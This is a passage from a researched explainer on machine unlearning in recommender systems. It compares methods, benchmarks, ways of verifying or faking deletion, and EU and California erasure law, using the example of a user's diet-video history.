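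The second change is to store the correction as a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. For a table of a million video embeddings with 64 numbers each, a full correction would contain 64 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with about 4 million numbers in total.

Finally, Obliviate trains the adapter briefly to repair the recommendations. This training pushes each deleted item below items the person hadn't chosen and keeps predictions for a sample of retained interactions close to the original model's.

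Obliviate took 24 seconds on the film data with LightGCN, compared with 1,182 seconds for retraining. Recall at 20, the share of the right films that appear in the top 20, rose from 0.231 to 0.233 with Obliviate and to 0.243 with retraining. Obliviate therefore recovered about a fifth of the recall lost because of the unwanted data.

Recall rose because the unwanted data were fake. The researchers had added interactions with films that the users had never chosen and probably wouldn't like, so that removing them wouldn't remove real preferences. This makes the experiment cleaner, but Hanna's views of fasting content are real and fit well with her running videos, so they may be harder to separate from the rest of what the model has learned.

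An adapter also leaves the original weights in place. Prakash and colleagues describe this as an advantage because engineers can reverse the correction. But anyone who removes the adapter gets the old model back, which is a drawback for someone who wants her data gone. To prevent that, the platform would have to merge the correction into the weights and delete the earlier version.

### Pushing items down

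Other methods run training backwards. In the small recommender from an earlier section, Hanna's like moved the first number in a fasting video's embedding from 0.50 to 0.55. To reverse this, an engineer can take a training step that increases the error on her like instead of reducing it. The model now predicts 0.55 for her, so the error is 0.45. With the same learning rate, the step lowers the number by 0.045, to 0.505, which is close to the original 0.50 but not equal to it.

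A second backward step takes it to 0.456 and a third to 0.401. The steps get larger because the error keeps growing, and nothing in the procedure stops it at 0.50. Practical methods therefore also train on retained interactions, which moves the weights back towards useful values.

The neighbourhood-aware method from Lubitzsch and colleagues works this way for generative recommenders. One part controls an item's neighbours, another makes the forgotten interactions less likely, a third preserves the retained ones, and a fourth keeps forgotten items from ranking highly for people with other histories. On three Amazon datasets, the method kept more than 95 per cent of the retrained model's accuracy and ran about a thousand times faster than retraining.

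Zhao and colleagues go further and change what counts as forgetting. They argue that because most people look only at the top of a list, a recommender has, for practical purposes, forgotten an item once it ranks the item low enough. They call this "unranking", and their method, L2UnRank, requires every forgotten item to rank far lower for the person than it did before.

L2UnRank first collects the interactions closest to the forget set. It gives more weight to users and items that have many connections or resemble the forgotten ones. It then calculates a Newton-style correction from this small part of the data, using a measure of error that penalises the model for ranking pairs of items in the wrong order.

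After the researchers deleted 5 per cent of the items from nearly 3 million Amazon book interactions, L2UnRank took 1.4 seconds to update a LightGCN model, while retraining took 8,601 seconds, almost two and a half hours. The ranking score was 0.079 with L2UnRank and 0.080 after retraining. Most of the speed comes from ignoring distant data. On the film ratings, the method took 0.63 seconds when it ignored that data and 45.8 seconds when it did not.

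That advantage may shrink on a large platform. With LightGCN, the method includes every interaction that shares a user or an item with the forget set. If each of Hanna's 200 videos has a million views, one request would involve 200 million interactions.

L2UnRank also pushed the forgotten films further down than retraining did, scoring 23.2 against 13.6 on a measure of how far they fell. On data from the review site Yelp, the two were almost equal, at 19.1 and 19.0. Zhao and colleagues count a higher score as better, even when it exceeds the score from retraining. In their spam tests, Lubitzsch and colleagues count any difference from the retrained model, in either direction, as an error, which is the right measure if the goal is to undo the effect of certain data. Hanna would probably be happy to see fasting videos fall too far, but a video that ranks much lower than her other viewing would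 explain could suggest to an attacker that she had asked the platform to forget it.

### Recommenders that can delete exactly

Neighbourhood models store a list of the most similar other users for each user, and recommend what those people chose. They have no learned weights shaped jointly by many people's data. Schelter, Ariannezhad and de Rijke (2023), in *Forget Me Now*, use this to delete interactions quickly and exactly.

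A common measure of similarity between two users is the number of items they share divided by the square root of the product of their history lengths. Suppose Hanna and two other users have each watched four videos. The first user shares two running videos with her, and the second shares one running video and one fasting video. Her similarity to each is 2 / √16 = 0.50. If Hanna deletes the fasting video, her history drops to three entries. Her similarity to the first user rises to 2 / √12 = 0.58, and her similarity to the second falls to 1 / √12 = 0.29.

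These are exactly the numbers the system would have calculated if she had never watched the video. Only similarities that involve Hanna can change, and users who share no video with her are unaffected. The software updates her entry in the other users' lists. In rare cases, she drops so far that somebody outside a list might now belong in it, and the software recalculates that list from the stored histories.

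Deleting one interaction took a median of 0.3 seconds on music data with a million users and 257 million interactions. Deleting Hanna's 200 views one after another would take about a minute, while rebuilding such an index from scratch can take hours.

The researchers also tested whether deletion removed an unwanted category from people's recommendations, using grocery purchases and three neighbourhood models. When a model recommended alcohol, meat or baby products to someone, they deleted that person's past purchases in the category. This worked for between 97.9 and 100 per cent of the people affected, but in the hair-loss experiment described earlier, even full retraining made no clear difference. Deletion probably worked better for groceries because people tend to buy the same ones again, so the deleted purchases were the main cause of the recommendations.

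Neural recommenders can't use this shortcut, because no formula gives their final weights directly from the data. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the ones before.

Older recommenders that only multiply user and item embeddings are an intermediate case. Engineers can train them by fixing the item embeddings while solving for the user embeddings, then doing the reverse. *Netflix and Forget* introduced Unlearn-ALS, which removes selected data from such models more aggressively than ordinary further training does.

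### Correcting the scores and leaving the weights

A shop that rents its recommender can't change the model's weights, because the provider controls them and sends the shop only scores. *Explain, Then Forget* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this situation, Causal Explanation-based Unlearning, that corrects the scores after the model has produced them.

Suppose the shop is a video service and its rented model recommends a new fasting video to Hanna. The provider's software searches for the smallest change to her history that would push the video out of her top recommendations. It can set each past view anywhere from 1 (fully counted) to 0 (ignored), and every view it turns down adds a penalty. If it has to turn one January view down to 0.2, that view gets a weight of 0.8 as a cause of the recommendation.

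When Hanna asks the service to forget that view, the service lowers the new video's score:

new score = score × (1 − α × w)

Here *w* is the weight of the forgotten view and α sets the strength of the correction. If the old score is 0.90, *w* is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the new score is 0.54. A pasta recipe that doesn't depend on the January view keeps its old score.

The shop can't do this with an ordinary interface, because the provider has to supply the weights. Calculating them in advance took between 3 and 10 seconds per user, and each result took up about 22 kilobytes. After that, the method handled a deletion request in 0.3 to 6.4 seconds, depending on the dataset and model. The slowest case was LightGCN on the million film ratings, where retraining took 4,209 seconds. In that case, 75.8 per cent of users had at least one right film in their top ten, close to the retrained model's 76.5 per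 cent.

The method partly resembles forgetting because it targets the effect of a particular view, whereas a topic filter blocks every fasting video, whatever caused the recommendation. If the corrections were accurate, Hanna's recommendations could match those of a retrained model.

In experiments, unlearning methods sometimes failed to match full retraining. On a set of Netflix ratings, with a simpler model than LightGCN, 85.5 per cent of users had a relevant film in their top ten recommendations before unlearning. Retraining without the forgotten data lowered this to 78.1 per cent, but Causal Explanation-based Unlearning left it at 85.3 per cent. That is much closer to the original model's result than to that of a model that never saw the data, although the business benefits from keeping recommendations accurate.

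The method also does not measure what the model's weights learned from Hanna's history during training. The provider reduces the influence of her past views while the weights stay fixed, which shows only how the recommendation depends on her history as an input. A recommender that reads her history for every request could get much the same effect by leaving out the January views.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer which interactions had been in the training data. On the film ratings with LightGCN, their attack was right 97 per cent of the time before the correction and 48 per cent afterwards (guessing would give 50). However, they assumed that the attacker could see both the original and the corrected scores, and such an attacker could ignore the corrected scores and still be right 97 per cent of the time. The fall therefore shows a weakness in that attack and is not evidence that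 the information has gone.

This is unusually precise filtering, and it would be misleading to tell Hanna that the model had forgotten her. The model's weights still reflect her views, other users still get recommendations influenced by them, and the old scores return if the shop stops applying the correction. The shop also has to keep a record of which view to correct for, or at least the weights calculated from it. For a shop without access to the model, this may still be the best option, and it could well give Hanna the feed she wants.

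### Recommenders based on language models

Language models fine-tuned on people's histories may also need unlearning. Training them to forget some examples and keep others can pull the same weights in opposite directions.

*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to separate the two by tracing which parts of the model contribute to its answers about the forget set and which contribute to its answers about similar examples it should keep. The software changes parts used only for the forget set to make the model forget, and parts used only for the other examples to preserve those answers. When a part is used for both and the two changes conflict, the software removes the conflicting component. Suppose preserving the good recommendations requires changing two weights by (1, 0), while forgetting requires changing them by (−0.6, 0.8). The −0.6 works against the 1,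 so the software can drop it and keep (0, 0.8). It can adjust the preserving change in a similar way.

The researchers removed a fifth of the training data from models trained on book and film ratings. With the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and the film data, the more precise version of CURE took about 3 hours, and retraining took 37. With the smaller GPT-2 and the book data, CURE took 10 minutes and retraining took 4.4 hours. After CURE, the GPT-2 model had a 72.9 per cent chance of scoring a liked book above a disliked one, compared with 74.2 per cent after retraining. Both language models are old by 2026 standards, so it is hard to tell how well the tracing would work on a current one.

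Another approach keeps the forgotten interactions out of the text that a language model reads. *Customized Retrieval-Augmented Generation with LLM for Debiasing Recommendation Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *Explain, Then Forget*, combines a conventional recommender with a language model. The recommender proposes, say, 50 items for a person, and the language model chooses among them after reading a selection from the person's history that omits the forgotten interactions.

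Changing one person's prompt can't affect anyone else's recommendations. The researchers report that unlearning was on average 4.5 times faster than with the best earlier methods, and that the system kept about 90 per cent of its original performance.

But the conventional recommender is unchanged and still proposes the 50 items. If 40 of Hanna's 50 are diet videos, the language model has only ten others to choose from, no matter how carefully the system has edited her history.

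### How much faster?

The table compares four recent methods with retraining. Each paper uses its own accuracy measure, so the last two columns can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Data and model | What the researchers removed | Retraining | Unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2UnRank (2025) | Amazon books, LightGCN | 5% of items | 8,601 s | 1.4 s | 0.080 | 0.079 |
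| CURE (2026) | Goodreads books, GPT-2 | 20% of training data | 15,800 s | 600 s | 0.742 | 0.729 |
| Obliviate (2026) | MovieLens films, LightGCN | Fake interactions for 20% of users | 1,182 s | 24 s | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Causal Explanation-based Unlearning (2026) | MovieLens films, LightGCN | 1% of interactions (for accuracy) | 4,209 s | 6.4 s | 0.765 | 0.758 |

The speed-ups range from 26 to about 6,100 times, but they depend heavily on how long retraining took. Three of the papers retrained LightGCN on the same million film ratings. Retraining took Zhao and colleagues 47 seconds, Prakash and colleagues 1,182 seconds and Zhang and colleagues 4,209 seconds. Hardware, settings and stopping rules can all affect the time. Causal Explanation-based Unlearning was 661 times faster than the retraining in its own paper, but it would have been only about 7 times faster than Zhao and colleagues' retraining.

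The datasets are also tiny compared with a large platform's. A method that takes a second on a million ratings may take much longer on 50 billion daily examples, especially if it has to find every interaction connected to a popular video.

### Do platforms use any of this?

None of these papers reports using its method on a live platform. The most direct evidence about current practice comes from the interviews with European companies mentioned earlier. At those companies, deletions reached the models only at the next weekly or monthly retraining. Some companies may use unlearning without publishing anything about it.

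Some companies have shown interest in unlearning. Obliviate came from Sony's research group in India, and two of CURE's authors work at Walmart. *Forgetting Fast in Recommender Systems* (2022) acknowledges a researcher who began investigating the problem during an internship at ByteDance. This doesn't show that Sony, Walmart or ByteDance uses unlearning in its products.

Speed is one obstacle. Lubitzsch and colleagues argue that a platform should handle small deletion requests within seconds or minutes. If full training takes a day, a method has to be about a thousand times faster to finish in a minute and a half. Several recent methods approach or exceed that speedup, at least in small experiments.

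The benefit may also be modest. If a platform retrains from scratch every week, a deletion request waits three and a half days on average, and unlearning can save only that wait. Platforms that rarely retrain from scratch would gain much more, but these methods suit their models least, because small errors from repeated approximate corrections can build up until a full retraining clears them.

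## How can forgetting be tested?

Researchers who have a model and enough computing power to retrain it can test fairly well whether it has forgotten something, though each of the usual tests can give misleading results. Someone who sees only the feed can find out very little.

Suppose the company behind Hanna's app tells her that its recommender has unlearned her 200 January views. An engineer there could test this by comparing the model with one retrained without those views, trying to detect the views in the model, or checking whether it still recommends weight-loss videos to her.

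### Comparing with a retrained model

For the first test, the engineer trains a new model without Hanna's views and measures how much its weights or predictions differ from those of the unlearned model. Chen and colleagues tested CURE by measuring how much the two models' predictions differed on the forgotten data.

The trouble is that two honest retrainings also differ. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, trained the same recommenders twice on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Accuracy mostly changed by about 1 per cent or less. They then compared each person's two top-20 lists by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on either:

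J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical lists score 1. The average ranged from 0.57, with film ratings, to 0.08, with places people had visited in New York. Two lists of 20 that share only three items also score 0.08 (3/37). So if the unlearned model gives Hanna a very different list from the retrained one, the unlearning may still have worked. Lubitzsch and colleagues call a large distance inconclusive for this reason.

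A small distance, which they take as a sign of success, may not show that a request like Hanna's has worked. Her 200 views are such a small part of the data that the original model may already be as close to the retrained one as a second retrained model would be. An engineer who changed nothing could then pass the test. To rule this out, the engineer has to measure the original model's distance too, and do several full retrainings to see how much retrained models vary, although unlearning was supposed to avoid full retraining.

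### When an attack finds nothing

The second test is membership inference. If an attack can still detect Hanna's views after unlearning, the unlearning has probably failed. If it can't, either their influence has gone or the attack is too weak to find it.

*CURE4Rec* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for recommendation unlearning that is unrelated to CURE, used a fairly weak attack. A small neural network took a user's embedding and the average embedding of the items the user had chosen, and predicted whether the data had been in the training set. Its accuracy was 72 to 76 per cent before any unlearning, 54 to 56 per cent after full retraining and 56 to 62 per cent after SCIF. Even full retraining, which produces a model that has never seen the data, lowered the attack's accuracy by only about 20 percentage points. The attack came from SCIF's developers, who wrote in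 *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* that the choice of attacker was not their focus.

Attacks can be much stronger when researchers build a separate one for each example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that the usual tests, which use the same attack on every example, had overestimated how well unlearning protected privacy in image and language models. Some examples were also far more exposed than others. To test whether the app had forgotten that Hanna watched the eating-disorder video with thirty views, an engineer would need an attack built for that one viewing.

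In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) build a demanding test of this kind. They train a model on a random half of a pool of examples, make it unlearn them, and then guess which examples in the pool it had trained on. If the unlearning worked, they should do no better than chance. From their success over many runs, they calculate a minimum value for ε, the number in the previous section's definition that limits how far unlearning may differ from retraining.

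An ε of 0.1 is strict. On a set of photographs, a Newton-style method had an ε of at least 142.5, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only models whose training error is bowl-shaped, and the neural network in the test wasn't one of them. Influence methods for recommenders rely on similar steps, so engineers should check whether any guarantee covers the model they use.

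Two other methods, whose guarantees do cover neural networks, passed. But one of them had a minimum of about zero even with settings that guaranteed only an ε of 100,000, so either the method forgets far better than guaranteed or the audit is too weak to detect what it leaves behind. Results also depended on the data. Training backwards on the forget set gave a minimum of 79.5 on the photographs but only 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays. None of the tests used a recommender, and testing each of the weaker methods took about 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which an outsider couldn't run on Hanna's app.

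A good test result can also become outdated. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that an example that is safe from attack can become vulnerable once other people's data are removed. If Hanna is one of thirty viewers of a video and twenty of the others delete their accounts, her view may be easier to detect in the next model than in this one.

### Counting who still gets unwanted items

ERASE, a March 2026 benchmark by Lubitzsch and colleagues, focuses on what people are recommended. It covers three tasks: collaborative filtering, session-based recommendation (predicting the next item in a visit) and next-basket recommendation (predicting what someone will buy on their next shopping trip).

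The researchers used nine recommender models, nine public datasets and seven unlearning algorithms. One of the algorithms, SCIF, was designed for recommenders. Three others, GIF, CEU and IDEA, are for models that work on networks, such as a network of users and items. The remaining three, Fanchuan, Kookmin and Seif, scored highest in a general unlearning competition in 2023. The researchers trained, retrained and unlearned with five random seeds, which took more than 13,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

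The researchers test forgetting in two scenarios. In one, people ask the recommender to forget their interactions with sensitive items, such as meat after they become vegetarian or alcohol because of an addiction. The algorithm handles one person at a time until it has removed 0.01 per cent of all interactions. In the other, spammers have added fake interactions equal to 1 per cent of the training data to promote certain items, and the algorithm removes 256 spam accounts at a time. The researchers judge spam removal by comparing the accuracy of the recommendations with that of a retrained model.

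For sensitive items they use a measure called Sensitive@k:

Sensitive@k = people who asked and still have a sensitive item in their top k / people who asked

Suppose Hanna and nine other people ask the app to forget weight-loss videos. After unlearning, four of them still have at least one in their top 20, so Sensitive@20 is 40 per cent. After full retraining, three of them do, so it is 30 per cent. ERASE subtracts the unlearned model's figure from the retrained model's:

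score = 30 − 40 = −10

A negative score means that unlearning left more people with unwanted items than retraining did, and a positive score means that it left fewer.

Sensitive@k counts people, not videos. If Hanna had 15 diet videos in her top 20 before unlearning and one afterwards, the metric would count her the same way both times, though she would notice the difference.

The retrained models' own results are in the appendix, and they matter more to Hanna than the comparison does. The table gives the range across the models tested on each dataset.

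| Dataset | People who still had a sensitive item in their top 20 after full retraining |
|---|---|
| Dunnhumby (retail) | 0% |
| MovieLens (films) | 0–0.1% |
| 30music (music) | 3–5% |
| Instacart (groceries) | 37–63% |
| Food (Amazon reviews) | 50–56% |
| Books (Amazon reviews) | 77–78% |

On the book data, more than three quarters of the people who had asked the system to forget still had a sensitive book in their top 20 recommendations. As in the hair-loss experiment, even perfect unlearning would leave many of them with items they didn't want.

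### Good scores from bad models

Results varied widely between the unlearning algorithms. The table shows results for four of the algorithms, calculated from the averages in the appendix. Accuracy is measured by nDCG@20, a measure of ranking quality, and shown as a percentage.

| Data and model | Algorithm | Sensitive@20, retrained | Sensitive@20, unlearned | Score | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, unlearned |
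|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart, DNNTSP | SCIF | 37.16 | 82.17 | −45.01 | 30.38 | 28.55 |
| Food, SGL | SCIF | 49.79 | 46.19 | +3.60 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| Food, SGL | GIF | 49.79 | 31.46 | +18.33 | 1.08 | 0.13 |
| Dunnhumby, Sets2Sets | SCIF | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.74 | 4.41 |

The first row shows a clear failure. After SCIF, 82 per cent of the people who had asked still had a sensitive item in their top 20, compared with 37 per cent after retraining. The recommendations were almost as accurate as the retrained model's, so an engineer checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. The other algorithms did no better as a group. One broke down, and the rest scored between −23 and −52.

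In the second row, SCIF seems to do slightly better than retraining. Its score is +4.29 in the main results, but the averages in the appendix give +3.60. Either way, the difference could easily be chance, because the retrained model's figure varied by about 3 points between seeds.

SCIF's recommendations on the food data were also more accurate than the retrained model's, even though the retrained model was meant to be the standard. Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that their one-day limit may have cut retraining short. That fits the film data, where retraining this kind of model took 22 to 23 hours, but not the food data, where it took four to six. Whatever the reason, matching a poorly trained model is weak evidence of good unlearning.

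GIF has by far the best score in the table, but its recommendations were almost useless. It showed sensitive items to fewer people partly because it no longer predicted what people wanted. On Dunnhumby, SCIF matched the retrained model's score of zero but lost more than half of its accuracy.

A model can also break in a way that looks like mediocre forgetting. With a model called SASRec on the book data, Seif's average Sensitive@20 over five runs was 80 per cent. The runs varied so much that everyone who had asked must have got a sensitive book in four of them, and nobody in the fifth. The damaged model had probably started recommending much the same books to everyone.

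An ordinary filter would do very well on this test. If engineers removed every sensitive item from the lists of people who had asked, without changing the model, Sensitive@20 would be zero. Accuracy wouldn't suffer, because ERASE leaves those items out when it measures accuracy for these people. The measure is therefore useful for comparing algorithms that researchers know change the model, but a company could get a perfect score without any unlearning. The same goes for the method from Zhang and colleagues that corrects a rented model's scores without changing its weights.

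### Small requests, one after another

CURE4Rec deletes 5 per cent of the training data at once, and up to 20 per cent in some extra tests. For its dataset of a million film ratings, 5 per cent of the training data is about 40,000 ratings. On a platform with 100 million equally active users, deleting 5 per cent is equivalent to five million people deleting their whole histories on the same day.

Lubitzsch and colleagues object that real requests are small and keep arriving, and that platforms retrain periodically, so unlearning is most useful for the few requests that arrive between retrainings. The same criticism appears in *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025), the workshop paper that led to ERASE.

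The size of requests matters because an algorithm that does little harm when run once can ruin a model when run hundreds of times. Kookmin resets some of the weights to the values they had before training, then repairs the model with other data. Its developers found that resetting 30 per cent of the weights worked best for one large request followed by a long repair. In ERASE, resetting that many wrecked the model after a few requests, and the researchers settled on 0.01 per cent. Seif adds random noise to the weights with each request, and the noise builds up faster than the repairs can remove it. One model lost 99.9 per cent of its accuracy after Seif had removed all the spam from a set of shopping clicks.

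SCIF was the most consistent algorithm overall, but it also performed poorly on very small requests. On part of the same shopping data, the right item was in the top 20 in 57.8 per cent of cases when SCIF removed 256 spam accounts at a time. When it removed them one by one, this fell to 3.6 per cent. Hanna's request would arrive on its own, so a platform using SCIF might get better results by waiting to combine it with others.

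CURE4Rec still covers some things that ERASE leaves out. It compares users whose data overlap a lot with other people's and users whose data overlap very little. On the film ratings, the attack's accuracy after SCIF was 57 per cent for users with high overlap and 62 per cent for those with low overlap, so people with unusual histories were harder to forget. Chen and colleagues also checked how forgetting affects users who haven't requested it. Methods that split the data into pieces, such as RecEraser, tended to favour the most active 5 per cent of users.

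ERASE also sets a much higher standard for speed. Lubitzsch and colleagues want unlearning to be at least a thousand times faster than retraining, with results within about 1 per cent of those from retraining. The methods in CURE4Rec were only about ten times faster.

Most of the algorithms missed the target. SCIF met it when removing spam from the shopping clicks, using a model called SR-GNN. It took 1.2 minutes per request, compared with 24 hours for retraining, and accuracy was the same. With another model and a large set of music data, SCIF took 129 minutes, only ten times faster than retraining. In the failed Instacart test, it took only about a second. Even the target may be too slow for a large platform, because a thousand requests at that speed take as long as retraining once.

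### What could an outsider check?

Hanna and a regulator without special access can see only her feed, so they can't tell whether the model has forgotten her views. The diet videos may disappear because the platform has filtered them out, or they may stay even after the platform has retrained the whole model, because her other interests still lead it to recommend them.

To find out more, an outsider would need further access.

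| Access | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model before and after | Whether it now treats the forgotten data differently | Whether the live feed uses the new model |
| Training logs | Which data the platform says it used | Whether the logs are genuine |
| A cryptographic proof, or a statement signed by secure hardware | That a certain program ran on certain data | Whether the program forgets well, and whether there are other copies |

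Comparing a model's predictions before and after it supposedly forgets data is not enough to show that it did, because a platform can fake the predictions. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) demonstrates one way to fake them. The provider keeps a list of the examples it was supposed to forget. When someone tests one of them, the software returns the kind of answer the model gives for data it has never seen, but the model itself hasn't changed. These fake predictions fooled tests based on predictions about 97 per cent of the time.

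Zhou and colleagues also developed a test that compares what happens inside the two models as they process the forgotten data and other, similar data. It rejected more than 99 per cent of the fakes and judged between 95 and 99 per cent of cases correctly. These experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the test would work on a recommender.

The test also has a drawback for Hanna, because the auditor needs the original model, the new one and the data to be forgotten. The platform would have to keep the old model a little longer and hand over her 200 views to prove that it had forgotten them. The auditor would still have to trust that the model it receives is the one that produces the feed.

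### Can unlearning be proved or faked?

A training log records which data the platform used at each step and the resulting weights, so an auditor can repeat the steps and check whether the weights match. However, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a platform can forge such a log without changing the model, so the log alone does not prove that the model has forgotten the data.

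The forgery works because a training step usually averages over several examples. Suppose one step used Hanna's like, which would raise a number in a video's embedding by 0.05, and another person's like, which would raise it by 0.01. The step raises the number by the average, 0.03. Likes from two other people that would each raise it by 0.03 would produce the same step. The platform can log those two likes instead, and an auditor who repeats the calculation will get the recorded weights.

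Real models have too many weights for a forged log to match perfectly, but a close match is enough. Auditors have to allow a small error because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different computers. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of such checks, reports that forged logs can reliably pass when the allowed error is 0.001.

Hanna is still harmed even if the same weights could have come from other people's data, because the platform chose those people for reproducing her effect on the model, which she wanted removed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the weights alone. A company can only show that it followed a certain procedure.

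Users could also try to catch a dishonest platform by planting a pattern in their own data. Hanna could repeatedly watch two obscure, unrelated videos one after the other, ask the platform to forget her, and later check from another account whether watching the first still leads to a recommendation for the second. On a popular app, her influence would probably be too small for this to work. Even in experiments designed for such tests, *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) found that a dishonest provider could pass them, and could also pass checks that repeat the training.

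A more promising option is for the platform to prove that it carried out the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A zero-knowledge proof lets the platform convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly on a fixed set of data, without revealing the data. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs the program and signs a statement of what it ran.

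The value of such a proof depends on the procedure. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that these proofs show that an algorithm ran. Proof that the platform trained a new model from scratch on a dataset without Hanna's views is strong evidence. Proof that it ran SCIF is weaker evidence, because SCIF left 82 per cent of people with unwanted items in the Instacart test. Neither proof would cover an ad model that trained on a separate copy of her views. Proving every step would probably also be very expensive for a recommender that trains on billions of examples a day.

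An outside body could also take part from the start. In *TrustErase* (2026), a verification authority trains the model, gives it to companies to run, and later certifies to users that a company has carried out an unlearning request. This might suit a hospital's diagnostic model, but an outside authority seems unlikely to train the recommender behind a large video app, especially if the recommender updates every hour.

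A regulator may have to settle for inspections that are sometimes wrong. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats each inspection as a statistical test, with a zero-tolerance policy towards violations. Suppose an inspection has a 30 per cent chance of catching a platform that hasn't unlearned and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest one. If the regulator inspects each platform ten times and accuses any that fails once, it will catch 97 per cent of the dishonest platforms but also accuse 40 per cent of the honest ones.

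## What does the law require to be erased?

Hanna has a fairly strong legal right to have her record erased, weaker rights over her feed, and an uncertain right over the trained model. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Object | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record | EU: rights to erasure and objection | Binding |
| Record | California: right to deletion | Binding |
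| Feed | EU: explained ranking and, on the largest platforms, an option without profiling | Binding |
| Feed | China: users can delete the tags behind their recommendations | Binding |
| Feed | EU: complete and permanent resets for minors | Guidance |
| Feed | EU: new consumer rules on unfair personalisation | In preparation |
| Feed | Australia: algorithmic feeds only for people who choose them | Planned |
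| Model | EU: a test for whether a model contains personal data | Guidance |
| Model | California: AI systems can contain personal information | Binding |
| Model | EU: duty to remove or shield sensitive data in models | Proposed |

### The record

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes Hanna's viewing history and probably also the topic labels and embeddings that the app stores under her user number.

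*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* requires a company to erase personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. Wanting the data erased is not enough on its own. According to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, people can demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data for the original purpose or processed it unlawfully. They can also demand it after withdrawing consent, if the company has no other legal basis for using the data, or after objecting to the processing, if the company has no overriding reason to continue.

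Hanna's options therefore depend on the platform's legal basis for using her data. If it relies on her consent, she can withdraw it. If it relies on "legitimate interests", which allow a company to use data without consent when its reasons outweigh the person's interests, she can object under Article 21. She has to give reasons based on her own situation, for instance that diet videos are bad for her health. The platform must then stop using her data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue.

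If the platform claims that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with her, Article 21 gives her no general right to object. But that claim is open to challenge. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that a social network must personalise content to provide its service.

Objections to direct marketing are simpler. Hanna needs no reason, and the company has to stop both the marketing and any profiling it does for it. So her firmest right may well concern ads, which Instagram's reset doesn't affect. The UK's data protection regulator considers targeted online ads to be direct marketing. Meta settled a British case on this question in March 2025 by agreeing to stop using the data of Tanya O'Carroll, a campaigner, to target ads at her, but the settlement sets no precedent.

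The company normally has a month to respond to an erasure request. Under Article 19, it must also inform any other organisation it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That helps if the app has sent Hanna's history to an outside company, but it doesn't cover the many models inside the same company.

Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, residents can request deletion without giving a reason, and the business normally has 45 days to comply. The right covers information that the business collected from the person. It is less clear whether an app must also delete a label it inferred, such as "weight loss". The Act also has an exception for internal uses that customers would reasonably expect, and a platform might argue that this includes recommendations.

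The state's regulations also allow a business to de-identify or aggregate the data instead of erasing them. It can leave backups alone until it next restores or uses them.

### Does pressing a reset button count as a request?

Pressing a reset button probably doesn't count as a request for erasure under the GDPR. The law doesn't require any particular wording, so a button could in principle be enough, but a company could reasonably take a label such as "Reset suggested content" as an instruction about the feed alone.

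A better argument is that pressing the button is an objection to profiling, since Article 21 allows people to object by automated means. If a regulator accepted this, a platform relying on legitimate interests would have to stop using the January views for suggestions unless it had compelling grounds to continue. A reset that expired after a while, like the one Romano described at TikTok, would then be hard to defend. The platform might still keep the views for another purpose with its own legal basis. No court or regulator seems to have decided the point.

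If a business receives a deletion request through the wrong channel, California's regulations require it either to accept the request or to explain how to submit it correctly. This protects someone who writes "delete my history" to customer service, but it is unlikely to help someone who has only pressed a reset button, because the button doesn't mention deletion. Hanna would be wise to make a written erasure request separately from any reset.

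### The feed

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, and any ways to change them, in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms don't have to list every parameter or explain how they weight each one. Hanna may therefore learn that watch time matters but not that one counter goes back 84 days.

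Article 38 goes further but covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* reproduces the wording, which requires at least one option for each recommender "which is not based on profiling". Hanna can choose that option and get a feed that doesn't depend on her January views. But Article 38 doesn't require the platform to delete anything, so she may see her old recommendations again when she switches back.

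How easy that option has to be to find and keep is disputed. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, filed a complaint in March arguing that YouTube makes the option counter-intuitive and difficult to reach. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, in preliminary proceedings, to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a feed without profiling that stays on once they choose it. The case shows that a court can treat whether a setting persists as a legal matter, at least for this option.

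In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA on the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over its addictive design, including infinite scroll and its highly personalised recommender. The finding concerns compulsive use and has little to do with whether old interests return after a refresh.

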